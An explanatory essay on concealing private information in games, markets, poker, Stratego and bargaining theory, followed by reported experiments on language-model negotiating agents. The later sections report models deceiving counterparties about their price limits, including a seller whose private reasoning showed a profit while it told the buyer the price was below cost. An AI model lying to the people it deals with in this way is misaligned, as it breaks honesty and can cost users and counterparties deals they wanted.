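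Player 1 does better by choosing a row at random once and repeating it forever. In state 1 it picks Top with probability 75%, and in state 2 it picks Bottom with probability 75%. After seeing Top, player 2 is 75% sure of state 1. It would then lose an average of 3 per round by playing Left, or 1 by playing Middle or Right. The calculation after Bottom is symmetric, so player 1 averages at least 1 per round. What player 2 has learned makes Right a poor choice, but player 2 is still too unsure of the state to play Left or Middle safely.

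These guarantees hold even if player 2 knows player 1's policy, including the 75%, as long as it does not know the state. In a game of N rounds, player 1 can earn more than N times the long-run value, but Aumann and Maschler showed that the extra is at most a constant times √N, so the extra per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the concavification rule from long-run averages to other payoffs that do not depend on any fixed number of early rounds.

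The theory assumes that the state never changes. An agent loses less by using a secret that will soon be out of date, because the rival has less time to benefit from learning it.

### Traders who hide what they know

A trader who knows that a share is underpriced faces the same problem. The trader's purchases push the price up, partly because other people infer that a buyer has private information.

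*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) provides the standard model. One insider knows the share's true value. "Noise traders" buy and sell at random, and market makers set the price after seeing only the combined orders, so they cannot tell how much of the buying comes from the insider. The insider trades gradually, and the price does not reflect everything the insider knows until the end of trading. Kyle found that doubling noise trading doubles the insider's profit, because the insider can trade twice as much without moving the price any further.

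The insider in Kyle's model hides its trades among those of uninformed traders and adds no noise of its own. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) extends the model by requiring the insider to disclose each trade afterwards, as regulation in some markets does. The insider then adds noise to its own trades, sometimes trading against its information, so that the market can't infer that information too easily from the disclosures.

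A simplified example shows why this can be profitable. A share is worth either $110 or $90 with equal probability, and only one trader knows which. Today the trader can buy or sell one share at $100, with its order hidden among others, but it must disclose the trade tonight. Tomorrow it can trade two shares at the new price, before the true value becomes public.

Suppose the market expects the trader to follow its information. If the share is worth $110, the trader buys, tonight's disclosure raises the price to $110, and the trader has made $10 in total. But it could instead sell a share today at a loss of $10. The price would drop to $90, and it could then buy two shares for a profit of $40, making $30 in total. The market would soon stop assuming that the trades it discloses reflect its information.

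In equilibrium, the trader trades in the right direction 75% of the time. A disclosed purchase then raises the price to $105 and a disclosed sale lowers it to $95. The table shows the results when the share is worth $110.

| Today's trade | Profit today | Tomorrow's price | Profit tomorrow on two shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | $10 | $105 | $10 | $20 |
| Sell | −$10 | $95 | $30 | $20 |

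Both trades bring the same total, so the trader is willing to randomise. It makes $20, twice what it would make if its trades fully revealed its information. Without the disclosure rule, the price would stay at $100 and the trader would make $30. Disclosure lowers the trader's profit and brings the price closer to the true value sooner. Huddart and colleagues found the same in the full model.

They call this behaviour dissimulation and distinguish it from manipulation. In the example, the market price allows for the one trade in four that goes the wrong way, so $105 is the correct average value of the share after a disclosed purchase. The trader makes its private information harder to infer, but prices are still right on average.

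### Bluffing in poker

A poker player who bets only with strong hands reveals that strength with every bet, so the opponent knows to fold. Bluffing, or betting with a weak hand, prevents this.

Suppose the pot holds $100 and player 1's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser. Player 1 knows which it is and can bet another $100. If player 1 bets, player 2 must match the bet or fold.

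| How player 1 bets | Player 2's best response | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|
| Winning hands only | Fold | $50 |
| Every hand | Match | $50 |
| Every winning hand and half the losing ones | Either | $75 |

With the third policy, one bet in three is a bluff. Player 2 risks $100 to win $200, so it does equally well on average by matching or folding. Player 1 averages $75 a hand with this policy, but would average $50 if player 2 could see the cards. Hiding the cards is therefore worth $25 a hand to player 1, but only if it bluffs at the right rate.

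Poker programs learned to bluff by searching for equilibrium policies. In the main method, counterfactual regret minimisation, a program plays against itself many times and shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned more. The program doesn't have to be told to bluff, because a policy without bluffs loses to opponents that notice. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, used more than 15 million core-hours.

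A strong current program is GTO Wizard AI, which its makers describe in Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. In 2022 it played 150,000 hands against Slumbot, the last champion of the annual computer poker competition, and won by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Strong professionals win about 5 per 100 hands against their usual opponents.

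Language models are weaker, though they have improved quickly. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands of poker against GTO Wizard AI. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as many as a player who always folds would lose. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16.

GPT-5.3's betting also revealed how strong its cards were. When the opponent opened with a raise, it raised again only with its best hands and called with almost all the others. An opponent who noticed this could fold to its raises and stop worrying about strong hands when it called. The models seemed to choose the best action for the hand they held, without accounting for what other hands the opponent would expect them to play the same way.

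Li and colleagues gave language models a library of rules written by expert players, including charts of how often to raise, call or fold with each opening hand. The table shows losses to GTO Wizard AI in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 8.7 |

Much of the improvement may come from avoiding blunders, such as misreading the cards, rather than from better concealment. Like the equilibrium opponent in the previous section's card games, GTO Wizard AI does not try to exploit patterns, so a rival that exploited patterns in the models' bets could win more than these figures suggest. Both teams also ran their tests before the GPT-6 models came out.

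### Hidden pieces in Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player sees where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, both players learn the identities of the two pieces, and the weaker piece leaves the board. Capturing a piece therefore means revealing one's own, and even moving a piece shows that it is not a bomb or the flag, since those cannot move.

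DeepMind's DeepNash was the first program to play Stratego at the level of human experts. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained it by having it play against itself, using a method that steers towards a Nash equilibrium (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website.

In one of these games, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, two of its stronger pieces, without capturing anything equivalent. But its opponent had revealed its 10 (the strongest piece), its 9, an 8 and two 7s, while none of DeepNash's remaining pieces had been identified. DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. In another game, it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave the move zero probability. Perolat and colleagues think this was probably to keep the 9's identity secret.

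DeepNash also bluffed. It chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy, the one piece that can defeat a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy.

Top human players could still beat DeepNash. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that its opponents on Gravon were far from the top level and did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 World Championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

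Their program, Ataraxos, is now the strongest. It cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. The table shows its results, including those in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side. "Search" means the program simulated possible continuations before choosing a move.

| Opponent | Game | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | Stratego, with search | 15 | 1 | 4 |
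| Visitors to the 2025 World Championship | Stratego | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked third | Barrage, no search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | Barrage, no search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | Barrage, no search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | Barrage, with search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses in its policy and use them in later games. He had three weeks for the 20 Stratego games and won only one. Ataraxos drew a new starting arrangement at random for each game, so he could not work out where its pieces were just by learning about its policy.

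Players who watched Ataraxos said its pieces were harder to identify from their movements than those of human players, and its starting arrangements were less predictable. It used some bluffs less often than people do, but tried others that people consider far too risky.

This unpredictability depended on how Sokota and colleagues trained the program. They rewarded it for keeping its choices varied and reduced this reward gradually. When they reduced the reward too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play then became predictable and often easy to exploit.

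The researchers also measured how much a player gains by reading its opponent's moves. During search, Ataraxos guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces are, using a network that learned from its own games how different pieces tend to be placed and moved. When they replaced these guesses with ones that assumed the opponent had arranged and moved its pieces at random, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2218 to 2148 on the Elo scale used in chess. A player with a 70-point advantage would be expected to score about 60% against its opponent, although the margins of error of the two ratings overlap slightly.

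## Why a bargainer hides its reservation value

In poker, whatever a player gains by hiding its cards, its opponent loses. Hiding information in a sale can also prevent deals that would have suited both sides. A bargainer's most sensitive private information is usually its reservation value, the worst price it would still accept. For the laptop buyer, this was $1,000.

### One seller, one offer

*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) uses an example simple enough to work out in full. A seller has an item that costs it nothing to supply and names a single take-it-or-leave-it price. The buyer's value v is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, where 1 could stand for $1,000. The buyer knows v and buys if the price is no higher than v.

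Suppose the seller doesn't know the buyer's value, v. At a price of p, the seller makes a sale with probability 1 − p, so it expects p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where the seller expects 1/4. The buyer gains v − 1/2 if v is above 1/2 and nothing otherwise, which averages 1/8. Together they expect 3/8. Since the item costs the seller nothing, the total gain would average 1/2 if every buyer got it. The other 1/8 is lost because buyers with values below 1/2 don't buy.

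If the seller learns the buyer's reservation value v before it names a price, it asks for exactly v. Every buyer then buys, so no surplus is lost, but the seller takes the whole surplus of 1/2 and the buyer gets nothing.

| | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value hidden | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Value exposed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Value exposed, and the seller pays 0.2 in advance | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

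Exposing a buyer's value harms only buyers with values above 1/2, and the harm grows with the value. Buyers with values below 1/2 get nothing either way.

Real sellers have to estimate what each customer would pay, and the effects are more mixed. Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, used a randomised pricing experiment to build personalised prices, then tested them in the field. Personalisation raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. Consumers lost overall, but more than 60% of them benefited, presumably because their prices fell.

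The outcome also depends on how much the seller learns. *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (Kuwahara and Mikami, 2026) restates a 2015 result by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris about a platform that knows the buyer's value and chooses what to tell the seller. In this example, the platform can produce any split that gives the seller at least 1/4 and the buyer at least 0, with a total of at most 1/2. The buyer's best split gives it 1/4, twice what it gets by hiding its value. A buyer that controls its own disclosure can also gain by proving only that its value lies in a certain range. Ali and colleagues describe such an equilibrium, in which the buyer's expected payoff is 1/6 and the seller's is 1/3.

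### Selling the secret before learning it

Full exposure adds 1/8 to the total gain, so the seller can afford to compensate the buyer. Suppose that, before the buyer learns v, the seller offers to pay to see v when the buyer does. Seeing v raises the seller's expected gain by 1/4 and lowers the buyer's by 1/8, so any payment between 1/8 and 1/4 leaves both better off in expectation. The last row of the table shows the result for a payment of 0.2.

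The agreement must bind the buyer, and the seller must be able to check what the buyer reveals. A buyer that took the 0.2 and then learned its value was 0.9 would want to back out of the deal, because it could make 0.4 by buying at the ordinary price of 0.5.

If the seller makes the same offer after the buyer has learned v, some buyers refuse. Suppose that refusing leaves the price at 1/2. A buyer with a value of 0.9 would be giving up 0.4 in exchange for 0.2, so it says no, as does every other buyer with a value above 0.7. The buyers who accept are the ones with less for the seller to take. Their average value is only 0.35, and the seller's expected payoff falls from 0.3 to 0.255, barely more than the 0.25 it would get without offering any payment. To persuade a buyer with a value of 1, the seller would have to pay 0.5. If it paid that to everyone, it would have nothing left on average.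 (A seller might also take a refusal as a sign of a high value and raise its price, which would make refusing less attractive.)

A developer could agree to disclosure terms for its shopping agent before any user has entered a spending limit, but a user who already has a high limit in mind would have good reason to reject them.

### When both sides hide

Sellers usually have a reservation value to hide too. For this case, Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a simple bargaining procedure that economists call a double auction in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The seller writes down an asking price and the buyer writes down a bid, and neither sees the other's figure. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no sale.

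Let the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v each be equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of each other. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, both sides follow straight-line rules:

- the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4
- the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12

To see why the buyer's rule is a best response, note that the seller's asking prices are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid b by a tiny amount, it wins a few extra sales at a price of about b, each worth v − b to it. But it also pays half of the increase on every sale it would have made anyway, which means against all asking prices between 1/4 and b. At the best bid, the two effects cancel:

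v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12

The same reasoning gives the seller's rule. Both sides exaggerate, and the buyers and sellers most likely to trade exaggerate most. A buyer with a value of 0.9 bids 0.68, and a seller with a cost of 0.3 asks for 0.45, so they trade at about 0.57. But if the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, the bid is 0.48 and the asking price is 0.52, so the sale falls through even though it would have created a gain of 0.2.

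In general, the bid reaches the asking price only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. A sale is worthwhile half the time but happens only 9/32 of the time, or 28%. The lost sales are the ones with the smallest gains, so the share of value lost is smaller than the share of sales lost. A gap of d between value and cost has probability density 1 − d, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d). If every worthwhile sale happened, the integral would run from 0 to 1 and equal 1/6, the most that trade could achieve. Since sales happen only when the gap is at least 1/4, it runs from 1/4 to 1 and equals 9/64, or 84% of the maximum.

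Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) point out in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that, because each side knows the other's rule, the two figures in this procedure reveal the value and the cost once both agents see them. With probability 7/32, the agents then learn that they have missed a worthwhile deal, but the procedure still requires them to walk away. If they expected a second chance, they would have less reason to make a generous offer the first time.

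Language models don't necessarily bargain as the theory predicts. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found that the side whose limit was exposed often got the better deal.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer procedure might seem able to rescue the lost sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can rescue them all. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

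- Each side knows its own value for the item but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere in a range, and the two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both sides want to maximise their expected gain in money.
- Either side can decline to take part after learning its own value.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidises it.
- Neither side can check the other's value, so an agent reports its value truthfully only if doing so pays.

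Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. This result holds for any sequence of offers and counteroffers, and for any mediator.

The revelation principle lets the proof cover every procedure at once. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both sides for their values in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying, since a lie would only replace its equilibrium strategy, which was already its best response, with a different one. It is therefore enough to show that no mediator can both get honest reports and complete every worthwhile sale.

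In the example with values and costs between 0 and 1, a buyer with a value of 0.61 can always behave like a buyer with a value of 0.60. It would get the item in the same cases and at the same prices, and gain 0.01 more than that buyer each time. If every worthwhile sale goes through, a buyer with a value of 0.60 gets the item 60% of the time, so the buyer with 0.61 must expect about 0.006 more, or it would lie. Adding up these steps from 0 to v shows that a buyer with value v must expect a gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. By the same argument, sellers must expect at least 1/6 on average. Honest reporting therefore requires a total gain of at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6. Somebody else would have to supply the other 1/6, which is the minimum subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated for this case.

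Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved that the double auction's expected gain from trade of 9/64 is the most that any voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can achieve in this example. They showed that a broker who controls the channel and maximises its own profit allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2, which leaves the traders worse off.

Hidden limits therefore protect each side's share of the gain, but they also cause some sales to be lost. A high-value buyer keeps part of its gain only because the seller cannot tell it apart from a lower-value buyer. To stop the high-value buyer from posing as a lower-value one, a bargaining procedure has to make posing risky, which it does by letting some sales to lower-value buyers fail.

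Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure secures at least half of the possible gains from trade, however the values are distributed, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. Ausubel and colleagues describe a 1994 result that competition also reduces the loss, with inefficiency in markets of m buyers and m sellers shrinking at least as fast as 1/m².

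The theorem does not hold without some of its assumptions. If both sides know that every possible buyer values the item more than every possible seller, a fixed price between the two ranges always produces a sale. A fixed price can also be efficient when there are gaps within the ranges. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces a sale only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, which is the only case where a sale is worthwhile. Ausubel and colleagues add that efficient trade may be possible when the two values are correlated, or when the agents know each other's values and are unsure only about how much the other side loses from delay. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that an agent's value for the item is unaffected by how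 much money it has, and found that efficient trade is then sometimes possible.

### Choosing the procedure before or after learning

The theorem also depends on each side being free to decline after it learns its value. Suppose the two sides sign a binding agreement before learning their values, and each pays a mediator 1/12. Both then report their values. If the buyer's reported value v exceeds the seller's reported cost c, the sale happens, the buyer pays the mediator c, and the mediator pays the seller v. Neither has a reason to lie, because an agent's report affects whether the sale happens but not the price that agent pays or receives. The mediator loses v − c on each sale. This loss averages 1/6 per negotiation, counting those that end without a sale, so the two fees cover it exactly on average.

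Before learning its own value, each side expects to gain 1/12 from this agreement, compared with 9/128, or about 0.07, from the double auction. Once a buyer learns that its value is v, it expects to gain v²/2 − 1/12. This is negative if v is below about 0.41, so a buyer with a value that low would refuse to sign. Myerson and Satterthwaite note the same weakness in an earlier scheme by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, which completes every worthwhile sale without a subsidy but leaves some traders expecting a loss once they know their own values.

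Even when neither side expects to lose, the two may disagree about which procedure is best once each knows its own value. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), gives the example of an item that is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with each value equally likely. A mediator could ask both sides for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, set the price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the item at $0 expects to gain $30 by telling the truth. If the seller claims $80 instead, it sells only to the $100 buyer, but at $90, so it expects to gain $45.

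To remove the temptation to lie, the mediator has to let some sales fail. Myerson compared three plans that give both sides a reason to report their values honestly. In all three, a seller who values the item at $0 always sells to a buyer who values it at $100, for $50, and an $80 seller never sells to a $20 buyer. When a $0 seller meets a $20 buyer, or an $80 seller meets a $100 buyer, a sale happens only with some probability. The plans also differ in the price that an $80 seller gets from a $100 buyer.

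| Price for an $80 seller | Chance of a sale in the other two cases | $0 seller expects | $80 seller expects | Seller expects before learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 5/6 | $33.33 | $0 | $16.67 |
| $90 | 5/8 | $28.13 | $3.13 | $15.63 |
| $100 | 1/2 | $25.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |

The plans treat the buyer the same way. Before learning their values, both sides would therefore choose the top-row plan, which completes the most sales. A seller that already knows its value is $80 gets nothing from that plan and would prefer the bottom-row plan.

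The three plans also rely on the mediator keeping each report confidential. Under the top plan, if a $0 seller learned that the buyer had reported $100, it would claim $80 and expect $66.67 instead of $50.

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, explained how the assessment of a decision rule depends on when people judge it. They gave an example of a rule that is efficient among those that give people a reason to be honest, but that everyone might still vote to replace. Bargaining over the procedure can also reveal private information, since a seller that argues for the top plan hints that its value is $0. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how revealing information this way can limit what informed agents can agree on. He found at least one way to organise the choice that lets them reach the same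 efficient outcomes as agents who commit before learning their private information.

### What verifiable disclosure changes

The argument for the theorem assumes that a buyer with a value of 0.61 can pass for one with a value of 0.60. If the mediator or the seller can check the buyer's value, for example by reading its agent's prompt, the buyer cannot pretend, and nobody has to pay it to be honest. Verifiable disclosure therefore removes the last assumption on the list. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) drops the requirement that honesty be in each agent's interest, and shows that agents can then reach fully efficient outcomes if they can also make their disclosures and actions conditional on each other's commitments.

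Each agent must still expect to get at least as much as it would by refusing. Suppose both sides reveal their limits and split the gain evenly, so every worthwhile sale goes through at a price of (v + c)/2. If the alternative is no trade, neither side has a reason to refuse.

But if the alternative is the double auction with both limits hidden, some agents prefer to hide theirs. A buyer with value v expects to gain v²/4 from the even split. From the double auction it expects (v − 1/4)²/2 if v is above 1/4, and nothing otherwise. A buyer with a value of 1 expects 0.25 when both limits are open and 0.28 when both are hidden. Open limits would let it complete a few more trades, but it would pay more in the trades it already makes. Hidden limits are better for every buyer with a value above about 0.85 and every seller with a cost below about 0.15.

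## What language-model agents do when their price limits are exposed

In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, language models whose price limits were exposed often got the better deal, although in theory a buyer whose limit is exposed keeps almost none of the gain from the trade.

### Haggling over groceries

The researchers had five models bargain over ten cheap groceries, such as rice and table salt. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller sent a message and named a price at the same time, under the rules of the previous section's double auction. If they never reached a deal, both got nothing. Each model bargained against itself in 80 negotiations under each information condition.

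The seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was drawn at random between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. An agent that did not know the other side's limit still knew the range it was drawn from. The table shows each side's average share of the possible gain, first when neither agent knew the other's limit and then when only the opposing agent knew both limits.

| Model | Buyer's share, both limits hidden | Buyer's share, its limit exposed | Seller's share, both limits hidden | Seller's share, its limit exposed |
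|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

In all ten comparisons, the agent whose limit was exposed did better. The researchers attribute this mainly to the opening offers. An agent that knows only the other side's range typically opens about a fifth of the way into that range, measured from the end that favors it. In about two thirds of negotiations, the other side could not accept that opening price. An agent that knows the other side's exact limit rarely opens beyond it.

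Suppose the rice buyer's limit is $2.50 and the seller's is $1.70. A buyer that knows only the seller's range opens at about $1.38, and a seller that knows only the buyer's range opens at about $2.82. If they concede at the same pace, they meet at $2.10 and split the gain evenly. But a seller that knows the buyer's limit opens at about $2.36 on average. They then meet at about $1.87, which gives the buyer 79% of the gain. The actual shares were closer to even because the uninformed agents conceded more.

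An informed seller could still have refused to go below $2.49, but the models didn't. They opened slightly lower and conceded more than when both sides knew both limits. The researchers suggest that an agent that knows a good deal exists tends to settle for it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in negotiations over several issues at once. The models worked out the other side's preferences accurately and early, but this did not reliably improve the models' own results, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement.

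The design of the grocery experiment could have favoured the exposed side. The two ranges never overlap, so a deal is always possible even if an agent opens with an extreme price, and at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal under every condition. Such openings could be riskier in a market where some sales are impossible.

The sellers also had little reason to be ruthless. The prompts briefly described each character but did not include an instruction to maximise profit, and the rice seller was a market vendor hoping for "a modest profit". The exposed buyer was not told that the seller knew its limit, so it had no reason to bargain timidly. The effect did not appear in Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model.

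The models tried to conceal their own limits. A GPT-5.2 judge scored the informed agents' honesty about their own limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In a negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a limit of $1.32 for a loaf of bread said it couldn't go below $2.30.

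The true scores may be even lower. One of the researchers scored 20 of the negotiations and rated them 0.6 points lower than GPT-5.2 did on average. Their scores matched only 27% of the time.

### When exact values make agents greedier

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, including much newer ones, and told every agent to maximise its own gain. The agents played three games:

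- **Trade:** two agents swap units of two resources that they value differently.
- **Bargaining:** a buyer and a seller take turns to offer a price for one item.
- **Auction:** three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time. The highest bid meets the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid meets the second-lowest asking price, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint, until a bid falls short of the asking price it meets.

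Under "least" information, agents knew only their own values. "Coarse" information added an outline of the others' private information: which resource the other agent preferred, whether a profitable price existed, or how the buyers and sellers ranked by value and cost. "Full" information gave everyone the exact figures.

The researchers measured trade and auction results as a percentage of the largest possible total gain. In bargaining, every sale of a given item creates the same total gain, so they scored how evenly the agents split it. An even split scores 1, a 75–25 split scores 0.75, and a failed negotiation scores 0.

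| Game | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Bargaining, six messages | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining, six messages | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Bargaining, six messages | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
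| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full information can reduce the total gain from trade because it shows an agent how unfavorable a deal the other will accept. Suppose agent A has three units of X and agent B has three units of Y. A values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55, while B values them at 95 and 5. If they swap all their units, A gains 30 and B gains 270, for a total of 300.

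If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain from giving all three units of Y for a single X. That trade raises A's gain to 120 but cuts B's to 80 and the total to 200. If A knows only that B prefers X, it knows an equal swap would help B but can't tell whether B would accept three for one.

The researchers call A's demand an extractive counteroffer, because it raises the proposer's gain but lowers the other side's gain and the total. In markets where B had more room to extract, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average number of extractive counteroffers per negotiation from 0.63 to 1.50. As a share of the possible total, B's gain rose by 11 percentage points and A's fell by 22.

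GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers under full information, but its total gain still rose. It had missed many good trades under coarse information, so it had more to gain from the exact values. In harder markets with ten resources to trade, full information also raised the total gain for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged.

### Good trades that never happen

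Erdogan's team calculated how much the buyers and sellers would have gained if every profitable pair that the auction formed had traded. This figure stayed above 99% of the maximum for every model, under both coarse and full information. The agents therefore met suitable partners but then named prices that ruled out a sale.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and a seller can supply it for 40. If each knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for 70 and the buyer might bid 50. The trade then fails, and they lose a joint gain of 40 because each tried to take most of it. Full information led sellers to ask for prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers to bid further below their values in all but one.

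Full information often prevented sales with large gains here, whereas hidden limits in the previous section's double auction prevented only those with the smallest gains. In markets where even the worthwhile sale with the smallest gain had a wide margin, nine of the ten models completed fewer sales under full information than under coarse information. A wider margin leaves more gain to compete for, and the agents had only one chance to name a price.

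### Who makes the last offer

In the bargaining game, an exposed limit does hurt an agent that can only respond to an offer. If the agents have only two messages, one names a price and the other accepts or refuses, much like the single offer in the previous section. When GPT-5.1 was the seller and made the only offer, moving from coarse to full information raised its share of completed deals from 69% to 97%. When it was the seller but could only respond, the same change cut its share from 27% to less than 1%.

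The researchers also gave exact figures to only one side. When the seller made the only offer, sellers who knew the buyer's exact limit gained more on average than sellers with coarse information in all ten models, as theory predicts. When the buyer made the only offer, sellers with exact figures did no better in nine of the ten models. In the auctions, the four models tested this way also followed the theory, with sellers getting a larger share when only they had the exact figures and a smaller share when only the buyers did.

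These results conflict with the grocery experiment less directly than they seem to, because the setups differed. In the grocery negotiations, both sides named prices at the same time over six rounds, so a seller could not make the buyer a final offer to accept or refuse. The agents in Erdogan's experiments were also told to pursue their own gain. How much a user loses from an exposed limit therefore depends on the bargaining procedure and the other agent's instructions, as well as on its model.

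Under full information, agents often made more deals, but the deals were less equal. With a four-message limit, GPT-5.1 agreed in 70% of negotiations under coarse information and 93% under full information, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about what a 94–6 split would score. Allowing more messages helped most models. As the limit rose from two messages to six, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5's agreements under full information rose from 0.24 to 0.92. However, Grok 4.7's sellers still took 99% of the gain when they moved first with a six-message limit.

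Hiding limits could also prevent a profitable deal. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 faced a GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller calculated in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of 2.6, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. It later refused a final offer of 26, and both sides got nothing.

### Different models and mediators

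Erdogan's team also paired GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 with one another. All six pairs did 5 to 15 percentage points worse in auctions under full information than under coarse information. Trade results again depended on the models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained 11 to 24 points from full information, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini lost about 10 points whenever one side had more room to extract value.

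In bargaining, the size of the possible gain mattered more. When the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost by 15 or less, full information helped every pair, in one case by 78 points on a 100-point scale. A price within such a narrow gap is hard to find without knowing where the gap is. When the difference was above 35, full information lowered the scores of pairs that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points.

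A mediator can use agents' exact values without revealing them to a rival. In a test of four models, a third copy of the same model acted as the mediator. It proposed a trade that aimed for the largest total gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. When the mediator had full information, its trades came close to the maximum total gain. When it had less, the agents did better by talking to each other, because the mediator could not ask questions.

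However, the experimenters gave the mediator the agents' true values. In the Myerson–Satterthwaite setting, a mediator has to get those values from the agents. The mediator's success therefore shows what it could do with verified reports, but not whether self-interested agents would report honestly.

The experiments have other limits. All the models used low reasoning effort, and the margins of error account for differences between markets but not for how much a model's answers would vary if it played the same market again.

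### Agents that give away their users' limits

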